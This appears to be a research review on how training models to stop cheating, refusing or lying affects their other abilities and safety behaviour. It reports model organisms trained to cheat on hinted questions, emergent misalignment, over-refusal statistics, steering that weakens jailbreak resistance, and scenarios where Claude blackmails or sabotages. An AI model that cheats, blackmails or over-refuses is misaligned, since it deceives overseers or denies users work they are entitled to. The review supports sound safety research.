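Some people argue that no method can fully separate dangerous capabilities from benign ones, because they are often the same capability, as in Barez and colleagues' example of software vulnerabilities. Diagnosing a poisoning likewise requires knowing what the poison does. Mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases toxic chlorine gas, and a model that has unlearned this can't warn anyone about it.

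Suppose facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C. A model that has forgotten C but still knows A and B can work out C again if it can reason. To prevent this, developers could remove A or B, which may have many harmless uses, or weaken the model's reasoning. They could also try to teach the model not to combine these two facts, but such a narrow exception is probably hard to learn and easy to get around. The problem should grow as models become better at reasoning.

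Defenders of selective methods can reply that much of the damage so far is unrelated to shared facts. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by an average of 12 percentage points, even in unrelated Wikipedia text.

The paper's own method, partial model collapse, has the model write several answers to a forget question, then trains it on one of them, favoring those that differ most from its original answer. After many repetitions, the original answer disappears, even though the training never directly lowers the correct answer's probability. The probabilities of that answer's words in unrelated text showed no overall rise or fall. Models trained this way also forgot more than those trained with rival methods at similar levels of general ability, so weak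 forgetting probably doesn't explain the result. But the forget set consisted of facts about invented authors, which hardly any other knowledge depends on, so the experiment shows that interference is avoidable without showing that dual-use knowledge is separable.

In an earlier experiment, unlearning removed a skill other than the one targeted. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B on science questions with random answers. The model still answered other science questions accurately, but it began to answer at random when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Losing the ability to answer science questions can't have caused this failure, because the model still had that ability.

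Most of the losses measured so far are therefore probably interference, and better methods should reduce them. Full separation is still impossible in cases like the bleach warning, where the benign answer *is* the dangerous fact. Nobody has measured how common such cases are. That would require a method that can remove a fact and leave unrelated knowledge intact, which even the most selective methods have not yet managed on dual-use subjects. The unavoidable share of the loss probably varies widely by subject, since almost no other knowledge depends on a private person's address, but much of medicine depends on basic virology.

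When harmful and benign uses depend on the same facts, developers can leave those facts in place and train the model to refuse harmful uses. Kale and Harris included a model trained this way in their comparison. The Llama version scored 0.05 for harmfulness and 0.48 for usefulness, a difference of 0.43, which was better than any unlearning method. It was somewhat less useful than the RMU and SimNPO models, probably because it refused some benign questions. The hazardous knowledge also remained available to anyone who could get past the refusals.

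## What suppressing a behavior costs in general ability

Training a model to refuse, or to stop cheating or lying, can make it worse at unrelated tasks, even though developers usually aren't trying to remove any knowledge. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English. Recent experiments have measured such losses in mathematics, science and following instructions, and some help show whether a loss was avoidable.

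### Two models trained to misbehave

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates methods by how much they suppress a behavior at first, whether the suppression survives further training, and how much general ability the model keeps. To test remedies, the researchers used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way.

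The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. Its training set had 2,000 questions, and 80% of them came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had said the answer was E. The training answers to these questions started with ordinary reasoning, mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option. He and colleagues made one version from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and another from the smaller Qwen3-4B.

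The second organism has no such trigger. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who was bored. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned.

To stop the cheating, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from sound reasoning that ended in the right answer. Gradient ascent made the original cheating answers less likely, while questions without hints served as the retain set. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compared four of the model's own answers to each question, scoring the right option +1 and the one suggested by the hint −1. The insecure-code organism had no hint to target, so they instead used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. For reinforcement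 learning, a judge model scored the organism's answers.

### How PEARL works

Because reinforcement learning corrects only what a model does in training, a model that rarely starts to cheat gets no practice at stopping halfway. He and colleagues designed a variant of GRPO, called PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), to provide that practice:

1. The misbehaving model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers save the answers that show the unwanted behavior.
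2. The model may get a short warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on good answers. This step is optional.
3. The researchers prepare three starting points for each question. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random place.
4. The model continues several times from each starting point, and only the new text gets a score.
5. Reinforcement learning on these scores compares only continuations from the same starting point, and it never trains the model to produce the borrowed opening.

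Suppose the model continues a half-finished cheating answer four times and recovers in one of them. The recovery scores +1 and each failure scores −1, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the recovery a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. If all four continuations had cheated, their scores would be identical, and PEARL would discard the group.

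He and colleagues also tried the borrowed openings without reinforcement learning, in a method called Prefix-SFT. The model learned to follow each opening with a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer.

### Why a low cheating score can mislead

The researchers tested each model on 200 new questions, with and without a misleading hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but answered with the planted option when the hint was there.

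| | GPT-OSS-20B: right without hint | Right with hint | Cheating rate | Qwen3-4B: right without hint | Right with hint | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
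| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after a warm-up | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen its lowest cheating rate, 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the questions with hints right, or one or two out of 200. Random guessing among ten options would get about 10%. The model had stopped choosing the planted option because it had mostly stopped giving usable answers, and He and colleagues note that gradient ascent made responses incoherent. The retain set contained only questions without hints, so the model could satisfy the training by failing whenever a hint appeared, much as failing whenever "Challenger" appeared satisfied it in the experiment on the space shuttle disaster.

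PEARL cut Qwen's cheating rate to 1.6% and left it with 48.1% accuracy on the same questions. On GPT-OSS, it cut cheating from 70.3% to 2.0%, and accuracy without hints was 58.7%, compared with 57.5% for the original model. That difference is two or three questions, too few to show an improvement, and there is no sign of a loss. Qwen's accuracy ended about four points below the original model's, but it had already lost seven points when the researchers taught it to cheat, and PEARL restored some of them.

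The Qwen results also allow a precision test, which compares methods that suppress a behavior about equally. GRPO after a warm-up and PEARL had nearly the same cheating rates, but accuracy without hints was 8.9 points lower with GRPO. PEARL avoided this loss, so the loss was probably interference. The borrowed openings may not fully explain PEARL's higher accuracy, because PEARL with the same warm-up reached only 42.5%. PEARL's main advantage on Qwen was that it worked without a warm-up. Plain GRPO did not, probably because almost all the answers it sampled involved cheating, leaving little to compare.

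These model organisms are a favorable case for removing a behavior without harming other abilities, because the researchers had only just added the cheating and little else had a chance to come to rely on it. A behavior that develops during pretraining, alongside everything else the model learns, could be harder to separate from other abilities. Rewarding right answers to multiple-choice questions may also have restored the ability that the test measures.

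The second organism avoids that last problem, because its corrective training was unrelated to multiple-choice questions. On questions without hints, the model scored 53.3% after PEARL, compared with 55.2% for the original. The same original model had scored 57.5% in the cheating experiment, so a gap of two points means little. Supervised fine-tuning on the same safety examples reduced accuracy more. PEARL also suppressed the misbehavior further, to about 1% of answers, compared with 3.8% for fine-tuning, so weaker suppression does not explain its smaller loss of accuracy.

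### Whether the suppression lasts

He and colleagues tested how durable the corrections were by training the models further. After 2,000 examples of cheating, GPT-OSS's cheating rate was 21.8% if it had been corrected with PEARL, 35.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% with GRPO. After 6,000 harmless mathematics and coding examples instead, the rates were 4.1%, 11.1% and 12.4%. On Qwen, however, supervised fine-tuning was more durable than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples, perhaps because it could target the hints directly.

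The difference was larger for the insecure-code organism. The researchers retrained the corrected models on the 6,000 insecure-code examples for three passes. Misaligned answers rose to 14.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% after GRPO, but only to 1.7% after PEARL. PEARL samples up to three times as many answers as ordinary GRPO, but its rate after retraining was still lower when both methods sampled the same number, at 0.12% compared with 1.50% for GRPO.

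In most of these tests, the method whose suppression lasted longest also preserved the most ability. One might expect the opposite, because longer-lasting suppression presumably changes the model more deeply. However, the researchers measured ability only with multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed a loss in writing or conversation.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Much larger losses of general ability have appeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers often train such a model to reason, then train it to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the loss of general ability that follows safety training the "safety tax".

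The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The DirectRefusal set had a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while the SafeChain set had long reasoning. The accuracy below is the average over competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
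|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but it lowered the model's score by more than reasoning training had raised it. Two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points on the science questions after DirectRefusal. SafeChain lowered the score less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests, so the comparison can't show whether DirectRefusal's larger loss was avoidable.

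Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning ability and safety seems unavoidable when developers train a model for reasoning first and safety second. But solving an equation doesn't obviously depend on a willingness to answer harmful questions, and later work suggests that much of the loss in reasoning ability comes from the training method.

#### Low-rank updates

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more of the model than refusal requires. Earlier research had found that refusals depend on only a few directions in a model's activations, while full fine-tuning altered most layers along dozens of directions.

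They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a restricted change:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *α* sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, *r* = 1 leaves 8,192 numbers to train instead of almost 17 million. *A* is then a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so an input *h* changes the layer's output by *α*(*a*·*h*)*b*. The change is zero for inputs at right angles to *a*, and for all other inputs it shifts the output only along *b*.

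Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same short refusals that had done so much damage in the earlier study. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to the original level, even with *r* = 1. Some abilities declined slightly, such as the largest model's coding, and others improved slightly. By the precision test, most of the ability lost in full fine-tuning was lost to interference. The refusals can't have made that loss inevitable, because the same examples did little harm when the update was small.

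Xue and Mirzasoleiman found equal safety on plainly harmful requests, but they did not test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so the small update may have produced shallower suppression. LoRA also did not work well when they applied it to an ordinary instruction-following model. They theorize that an unnecessarily large update does less damage when the ability to be preserved is spread over many dimensions, as they believe reasoning is.

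#### Better-matched training data

Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so training on them also pushes the model toward an unfamiliar way of thinking and writing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite the reasoning and refusals in its own words before training it on them. They kept the original if a rewrite was too long or had turned into commentary on the task.

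They tested this on s1.1-7B with three sets of safety examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original and rewritten | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5%, 96.3% | 77% |
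| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4%, 98.4% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4%, 98.1% | 20% |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because the two versions were equally safe. Changing only the wording eliminated over half of its loss in general ability, so that part was avoidable. With all three sets, the model still lost between 9 and 16 points, and this remaining loss is unexplained. It may come from interference that rewriting doesn't fix, or the safety training may have removed something that reasoning depends on. The low-rank results make interference more likely, but nobody has shown this for the same model and examples.

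#### Removing the conflict between gradients

A third remedy works on the training steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as the drop in average reasoning score from before safety training to after it, or zero if the score doesn't drop. At each step, they compute one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

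*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ.

This removes the part that would harm reasoning. In the earlier two-parameter example, the formula gives the same corrected step that left the retained ability unharmed. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, but their method also trains the models on mathematics and coding. If the mathematics and coding training added five points and safety training took five away, their definition would give a tax of zero even though safety training had done damage.

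### What automated researchers found when they fixed ten failures

Whether a study finds a loss of general ability also depends on how small a loss its tests can detect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose and test many training methods for reducing each of ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's public summary, the resulting fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

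The best method for each problem reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions, such as a word limit, in all ten cases. In five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. General knowledge and grade-school mathematics usually stayed about the same, although mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained not to exploit flaws in its goals.

The study rejected a method for lost ability only if the method's whole 95% confidence interval was below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Each of the ten drops in following instructions could therefore be due to chance, but if the tests were independent and the training had no effect, all ten scores would drop only about once in 1,000 times. The tests weren't fully independent, because they used the same 200 prompts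 and only five original models, but a real loss still seems likely.

The cause of the loss in instruction following is unclear. The agents noticed that a model trained to ignore pressure to lie may also learn to ignore other added text, including harmless instructions about format. Their best method against deception included examples meant to prevent this, but the model still got worse at following instructions. Better examples might eliminate the loss. With prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, some of the loss could also come from removing a function the model needs, if obeying hidden instructions and obeying the user rely on the same general readiness to comply.

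The agents also found that a model can easily look safer by refusing more. In a separate experiment on GLM-4-32B, a larger model, they tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined measure of improvement, where 100 would mean that no measured harm remained, and the best rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. Chen and colleagues think some method may achieve the higher score without the extra refusals, but twelve agents searched for a week and did not find one.

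## How a correction spreads to other safety behavior

Developers whose model refuses too much need the opposite correction. The operator of a medical chatbot, for example, may want it to give advice that a general assistant would decline to give. Retraining a model for every such use would be expensive, so developers may want to reduce refusals on one subject only. In experiments, doing this often reduced refusals on other subjects too.

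### Fewer refusals on one subject

Mushtaq and colleagues reduced refusals on one subject at a time in two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured refusals on seven subjects. One target was cybersecurity. The other was a broad category they called safety, with prompts from four public test sets. These are the percentages of prompts that Mistral refused:

| Subject | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals reduced | Safety refusals reduced | Safety refusals reduced, with a retain set |
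|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

The cybersecurity change spread mainly to safety, but the safety change spread much further. It lowered refusals on safety, cybersecurity and bias by about 57 percentage points each, even though it targeted only safety. In Qwen, reducing safety refusals from 98% to 18.3% also reduced cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13% and bias refusals from 100% to 62%.

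Mistral's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%, partly because the researchers selected versions of the models whose scores on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. Developers who checked only general knowledge would have noticed almost nothing. Those who also checked for needless refusals might have seen an improvement, since Qwen's refusals of harmless requests fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

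Mushtaq and colleagues then added a retain set of refusals on the other subjects, along with ordinary harmless requests. As the last column of the table shows, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, but its bias refusals recovered less than a third of what they had lost. Qwen's refusals recovered partially, with cybersecurity at 55% and bias at 70%.

Ordinary fine-tuning with a retain set worked better on Mistral. It reduced safety refusals further, to 27.7%, yet the model still refused 96% of the bias prompts, so by the precision test, most of the loss on bias was avoidable. However, the model now refused 99% of the cybersecurity prompts, up from 67% originally. The retain set must have taught it new refusals, so some of the apparent recovery may also come from new training rather than from preserving existing refusals. This method also lowered the MMLU score by three points.

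The wider spread from safety matches the overlap between subjects in the original Mistral model, as the spread from cybersecurity to safety did. In that model, the direction for safety overlapped with every other subject. However, the safety category was so broad that some of its prompts may have touched on the other subjects.

Refusals on different subjects probably share some mechanisms, such as the general "harmful request" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If developers weaken the shared signal, the model refuses less on every subject. A more precise correction would change only how requests on one subject trigger the signal.

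### When needless refusals protect against disguised requests

A correction can also leave ordinary refusals almost intact but make them easier to get around. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) compared five steering methods for stopping four models from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In the main experiment, they also gave each method examples of harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

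Most of the methods worked. On a difficult set of harmless questions, the best one raised Llama 8B's answer rate from 43% to 100%. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly stayed about the same. The researchers then tested the models on plainly harmful requests and on adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). The scores below run from 0 to 1 (safest), and the ranges cover the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
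|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.50 |

Steering reduced safety under adversarial prompts in all 20 combinations of model and method. Three of the four models were already weak, scoring 0.60 or less before steering.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations and found that harmful requests in adversarial prompts produced activations close to those for harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will therefore also make it more willing to answer the harmful ones in adversarial prompts.

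The smoke detector principle suggests why removing needless refusals, which are a model's false alarms, could make the model less safe. If a model can't reliably tell disguised harmful requests from harmless ones, it has to refuse some harmless ones to stop some of the disguised ones. The excessive caution may therefore have had a hidden function. Methods that reduced needless refusals more also tended to weaken the models' resistance to harmful requests more, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

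But it can't be the whole explanation. One method made Llama 8B answer fewer of the difficult harmless questions, 22% instead of 43%, yet the model's safety score under adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests, still fell from 0.55 to 0.36. That combination looks more like interference.

The most careful method also weakened safety. It finds one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, and removes from the first whatever the two share. On Llama 8B, safety on plain requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but under adversarial prompts it fell from 0.55 to 0.30. The damage may be unavoidable, or it may have occurred because the examples used to find the two directions included no adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé suggest that developers could tune the steering on such prompts, but warn that this might not protect against new kinds.

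Steering models to trust a supplied document over their own memory produced a similar pattern. This trust is useful when the document contains newer information. The steered models could still answer from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading text confused them more often. A model's reluctance to believe a document also protects it when the document is wrong.

### Behaviors that a model has learned to group together

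A correction can also spread for reasons other than shared machinery. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. He and colleagues later used the same effect to create their insecure-code model organism. Mushtaq and colleagues also apply the term to their own results, but a model that refuses less has not necessarily become malicious.

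Emergent misalignment could be an example of spread by association. In the text models learn from, people who secretly plant security flaws are often malicious in other ways, so training a model to plant flaws may also make it act more like those people in general. Another experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave in other ways as if it were living in the 19th century. Random damage to shared parameters would be unlikely to produce such a coherent change.

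The same thing could happen when developers remove a behavior. Suppose a model has learned about 100 characters. Eighty of them flatter people, and 72 of those are warm. The other 20 are candid, and only 6 of those are warm. At first, 78% of the characters are warm. If developers train the model not to flatter and it then imitates only the candid characters, the share that are warm falls to 30%. But if all the training examples are both candid and warm, only the 6 warm candid characters fit. A real model doesn't choose from a list like this, but the example shows why better training data can prevent spread by association.

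#### Warmth and sycophancy

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher report in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) that models trained to give warmer answers also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

Errors in the training answers probably don't explain the change, because the instructions for making answers warmer included preserving all factual details. A plausible explanation is that the model associates warmth with sycophantic people. But the instructions also included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings, and a model might learn from this to validate the user's beliefs as well. The training would then have taught part of the sycophancy more directly.

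This finding doesn't show that training a model to flatter less would make it colder, because learning one behavior may bring out a second even if removing the second wouldn't affect the first.

#### Creating a link on purpose

It is hard to prove where such a link came from in an ordinary model, because nobody can trace every relevant document in its training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, therefore created links of their own. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviors:

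| Character | Behavior that the researchers later trained | Behavior that they did not train |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum physics and computing | Wanting to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a playful rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships |

For each character, they trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents, such as encyclopedia articles and news stories, that described both behaviors. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior. Finally, they collected 100 of its answers to questions about the second behavior and had another AI model judge them.

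In the two models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began to urge users to let their friendships go. The second behavior never appeared after training on the documents alone, or after the same fine-tuning without them. Testing the model before fine-tuning would therefore have missed the problem.

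The effect was also fairly specific. When the researchers trained Qwen on a similar behavior, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum physics, the second behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers. This suggests that not just any further training would have brought it out. But the documents about Acaciawl also said that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree, which probably made the link more specific than most links in real text.

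Two behaviors could also be linked through a third. In one experiment, some documents said that Ducky discouraged friendships, and others described a different character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant answers, although no document had mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. Developers who search for documents containing both behaviors may therefore not find the source of an unwanted side effect.

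Even without any fine-tuning, telling Qwen to adopt the first behavior raised the second to between 45% and 56% on average, and steering toward the first raised the second to as much as 90%. Hahm and colleagues then removed any overlap between the directions for the two behaviors, but with the best settings the second still appeared in 60% to 80% of answers. Each of these figures is the highest result from many settings, with only ten answers per setting, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, protecting a direction in the activations may not be enough to stop a side effect that comes from a learned association.

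#### Cutting the link

The researchers also used negative preference optimization to make the model unlearn the second behavior before they trained it on the first. The first behavior then appeared in 98% to 100% of answers, and the second in none. For example, Qwen could still learn to prefer owls after it had unlearned its link to acacia trees. This is evidence that linked behaviors don't have to depend on each other.

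This conclusion is limited because the model had never shown either behavior before the unlearning. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when developers remove one of two established behaviors. The researchers also knew exactly which behavior to unlearn, whereas in practice developers may not know that a link exists until it causes trouble.

Hahm and colleagues also trained some of the second behaviors to see whether the first would appear. The results depended on which behavior was trained, so a link in one direction doesn't guarantee a link in the other. It is unclear how often such links form in ordinary pretraining, where the documents are far more varied and rarely describe a made-up character so consistently.

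### Side effects that developers can choose

Some side effects are useful, and developers can even choose them. Dang and colleagues did so when they raised or lowered Zephyr's truthfulness by changing the direction used in representation misdirection. They got similar results with Mistral 7B:

| Mistral 7B | Truthfulness | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
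| Pushed in a random direction | 28.6% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| Pushed toward truthfulness | 34.1% | 25.0% | 53.0% |
| Truthfulness direction erased | 24.1% | 29.7% | 50.2% |

Pushing toward truthfulness removed as much hazardous knowledge as pushing in a random direction, and lowered general knowledge by only 0.6 points more. Developers who had already decided to use this method could therefore improve truthfulness with little additional loss. The results are also evidence against lost function as the explanation for the changes in truthfulness. If truthfulness had relied on the hazardous knowledge, it should have fallen whenever that knowledge was removed, but it rose or fell depending on the direction.

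Unlearning toward another direction, one for naming a country's capital, made Mistral better at this task when the prompt didn't state it. When the prompt contained only a country's name, the model gave the capital 11.9% of the time before unlearning and 70.4% after. The original model had scored 91.5% when the prompt asked for the capital, so the unlearning brought out knowledge that was already there.

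Larger improvements could also bring more damage to other abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction based on worked examples raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 10.1% to 47.2% when the prompt contained no examples. The general-knowledge score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 69.0%. The model also kept much of its hazardous knowledge.

Someone could use the same technique to do harm. A direction for positive sentiment raised the share of negative passages that Zephyr labeled as positive from 13.3% to 44.9%. A direction for refusal made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless request in one test, while another variant nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful ones. Dang and colleagues warn that such methods could suppress safety behavior, and recommend that developers document and review the texts and the direction before using them.

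### Corrections that stay narrow

Many corrections have the opposite problem and hardly spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

A narrow correction can reassure developers who are worried about collateral damage, but it is less reassuring if the target behavior is a symptom of something broader. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios in which an AI system could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests.

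The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it did the right thing, but this reduced misbehavior only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations. The low score on the original test was therefore misleading, because most of the problem remained and the test could no longer detect it.

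Training worked better with very different examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Misbehavior on the original test fell to a similarly low rate with about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of test-like scenarios. This training also produced the best overall result in the separate audit.

Changing the setting from action to advice was not enough to make the correction spread; the quality of the advice was also crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this final rewrite, misbehavior was 19%, almost as high as before any correction.

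Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In their best experiment of this kind, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. If the documents and stories work by teaching the model what sort of character it is, this is a case where spread by association is beneficial.

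Another result supports that explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Its earlier safety training seems partly tied to that name, so the good behavior did not fully carry over when the model played a different character.

Training on documents doesn't always have such lasting effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about misaligned AI systems before its final stages of training. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of conversations and agents, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned systems. The two companies used different models,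 documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

Breaking a general safeguard may also be easier than building one. Mushtaq and colleagues weakened refusals on many subjects using only several hundred prompts about one, while Kutasov and colleagues used thousands of examples of good behavior and saw little improvement in situations unlike those examples. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but a plausible explanation is that many refusals can fail together if they use the same internal signal, whereas a model that learns to behave well in one scenario may not recognize that the same principle applies in another.

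## Unwanted traits that turned out to do protective work

Correcting a model's behavior may disable some safeguards by removing something they need to recognize a problem. A model can hardly hold back a racial stereotype if it doesn't detect that a question concerns race, and a model that never hesitates may not stop before doing something reckless. Researchers have found several possible examples, though some of the evidence for each also fits another explanation.

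### Noticing race

The clearest case is the racial bias in Meta's Llama 3. Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts that tested for the same stereotypes in two ways. Explicit prompts asked, for example, how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to match such words itself. In the 70B model, safety training cut explicit bias to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. (*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) suggests that "indirect" may be a better word than "implicit" for this kind of test, because it shows an association without showing that the association is automatic.)

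Sun and colleagues think the trained model no longer treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial, so its safeguard did not activate and the model relied on its ordinary associations, which link the color black with negative things.

The model's answers fit this explanation. The safety-trained model's bias was 38.5% when the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white". It was 93.6% when the prompts made clear that "black" and "white" meant colors, almost the same as when their meaning was ambiguous.

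#### Looking for race in the activations

Sun and colleagues checked whether the model had stopped representing race by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to test how the output changes. They asked the smaller Llama 3 8B whether a masked word referred to race or color, then replaced the masked word's activations with those that "black" or "white" had produced in an implicit prompt. If the copied activations represented a color, the answer "color" should become more likely.

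They measured this with a race-blind score,

change in the probability of "color" − change in the probability of "race",

averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the copied activations pointed more toward color.

| Source of the copied activations | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", meaning left open | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", clearly colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
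| Names associated with a race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

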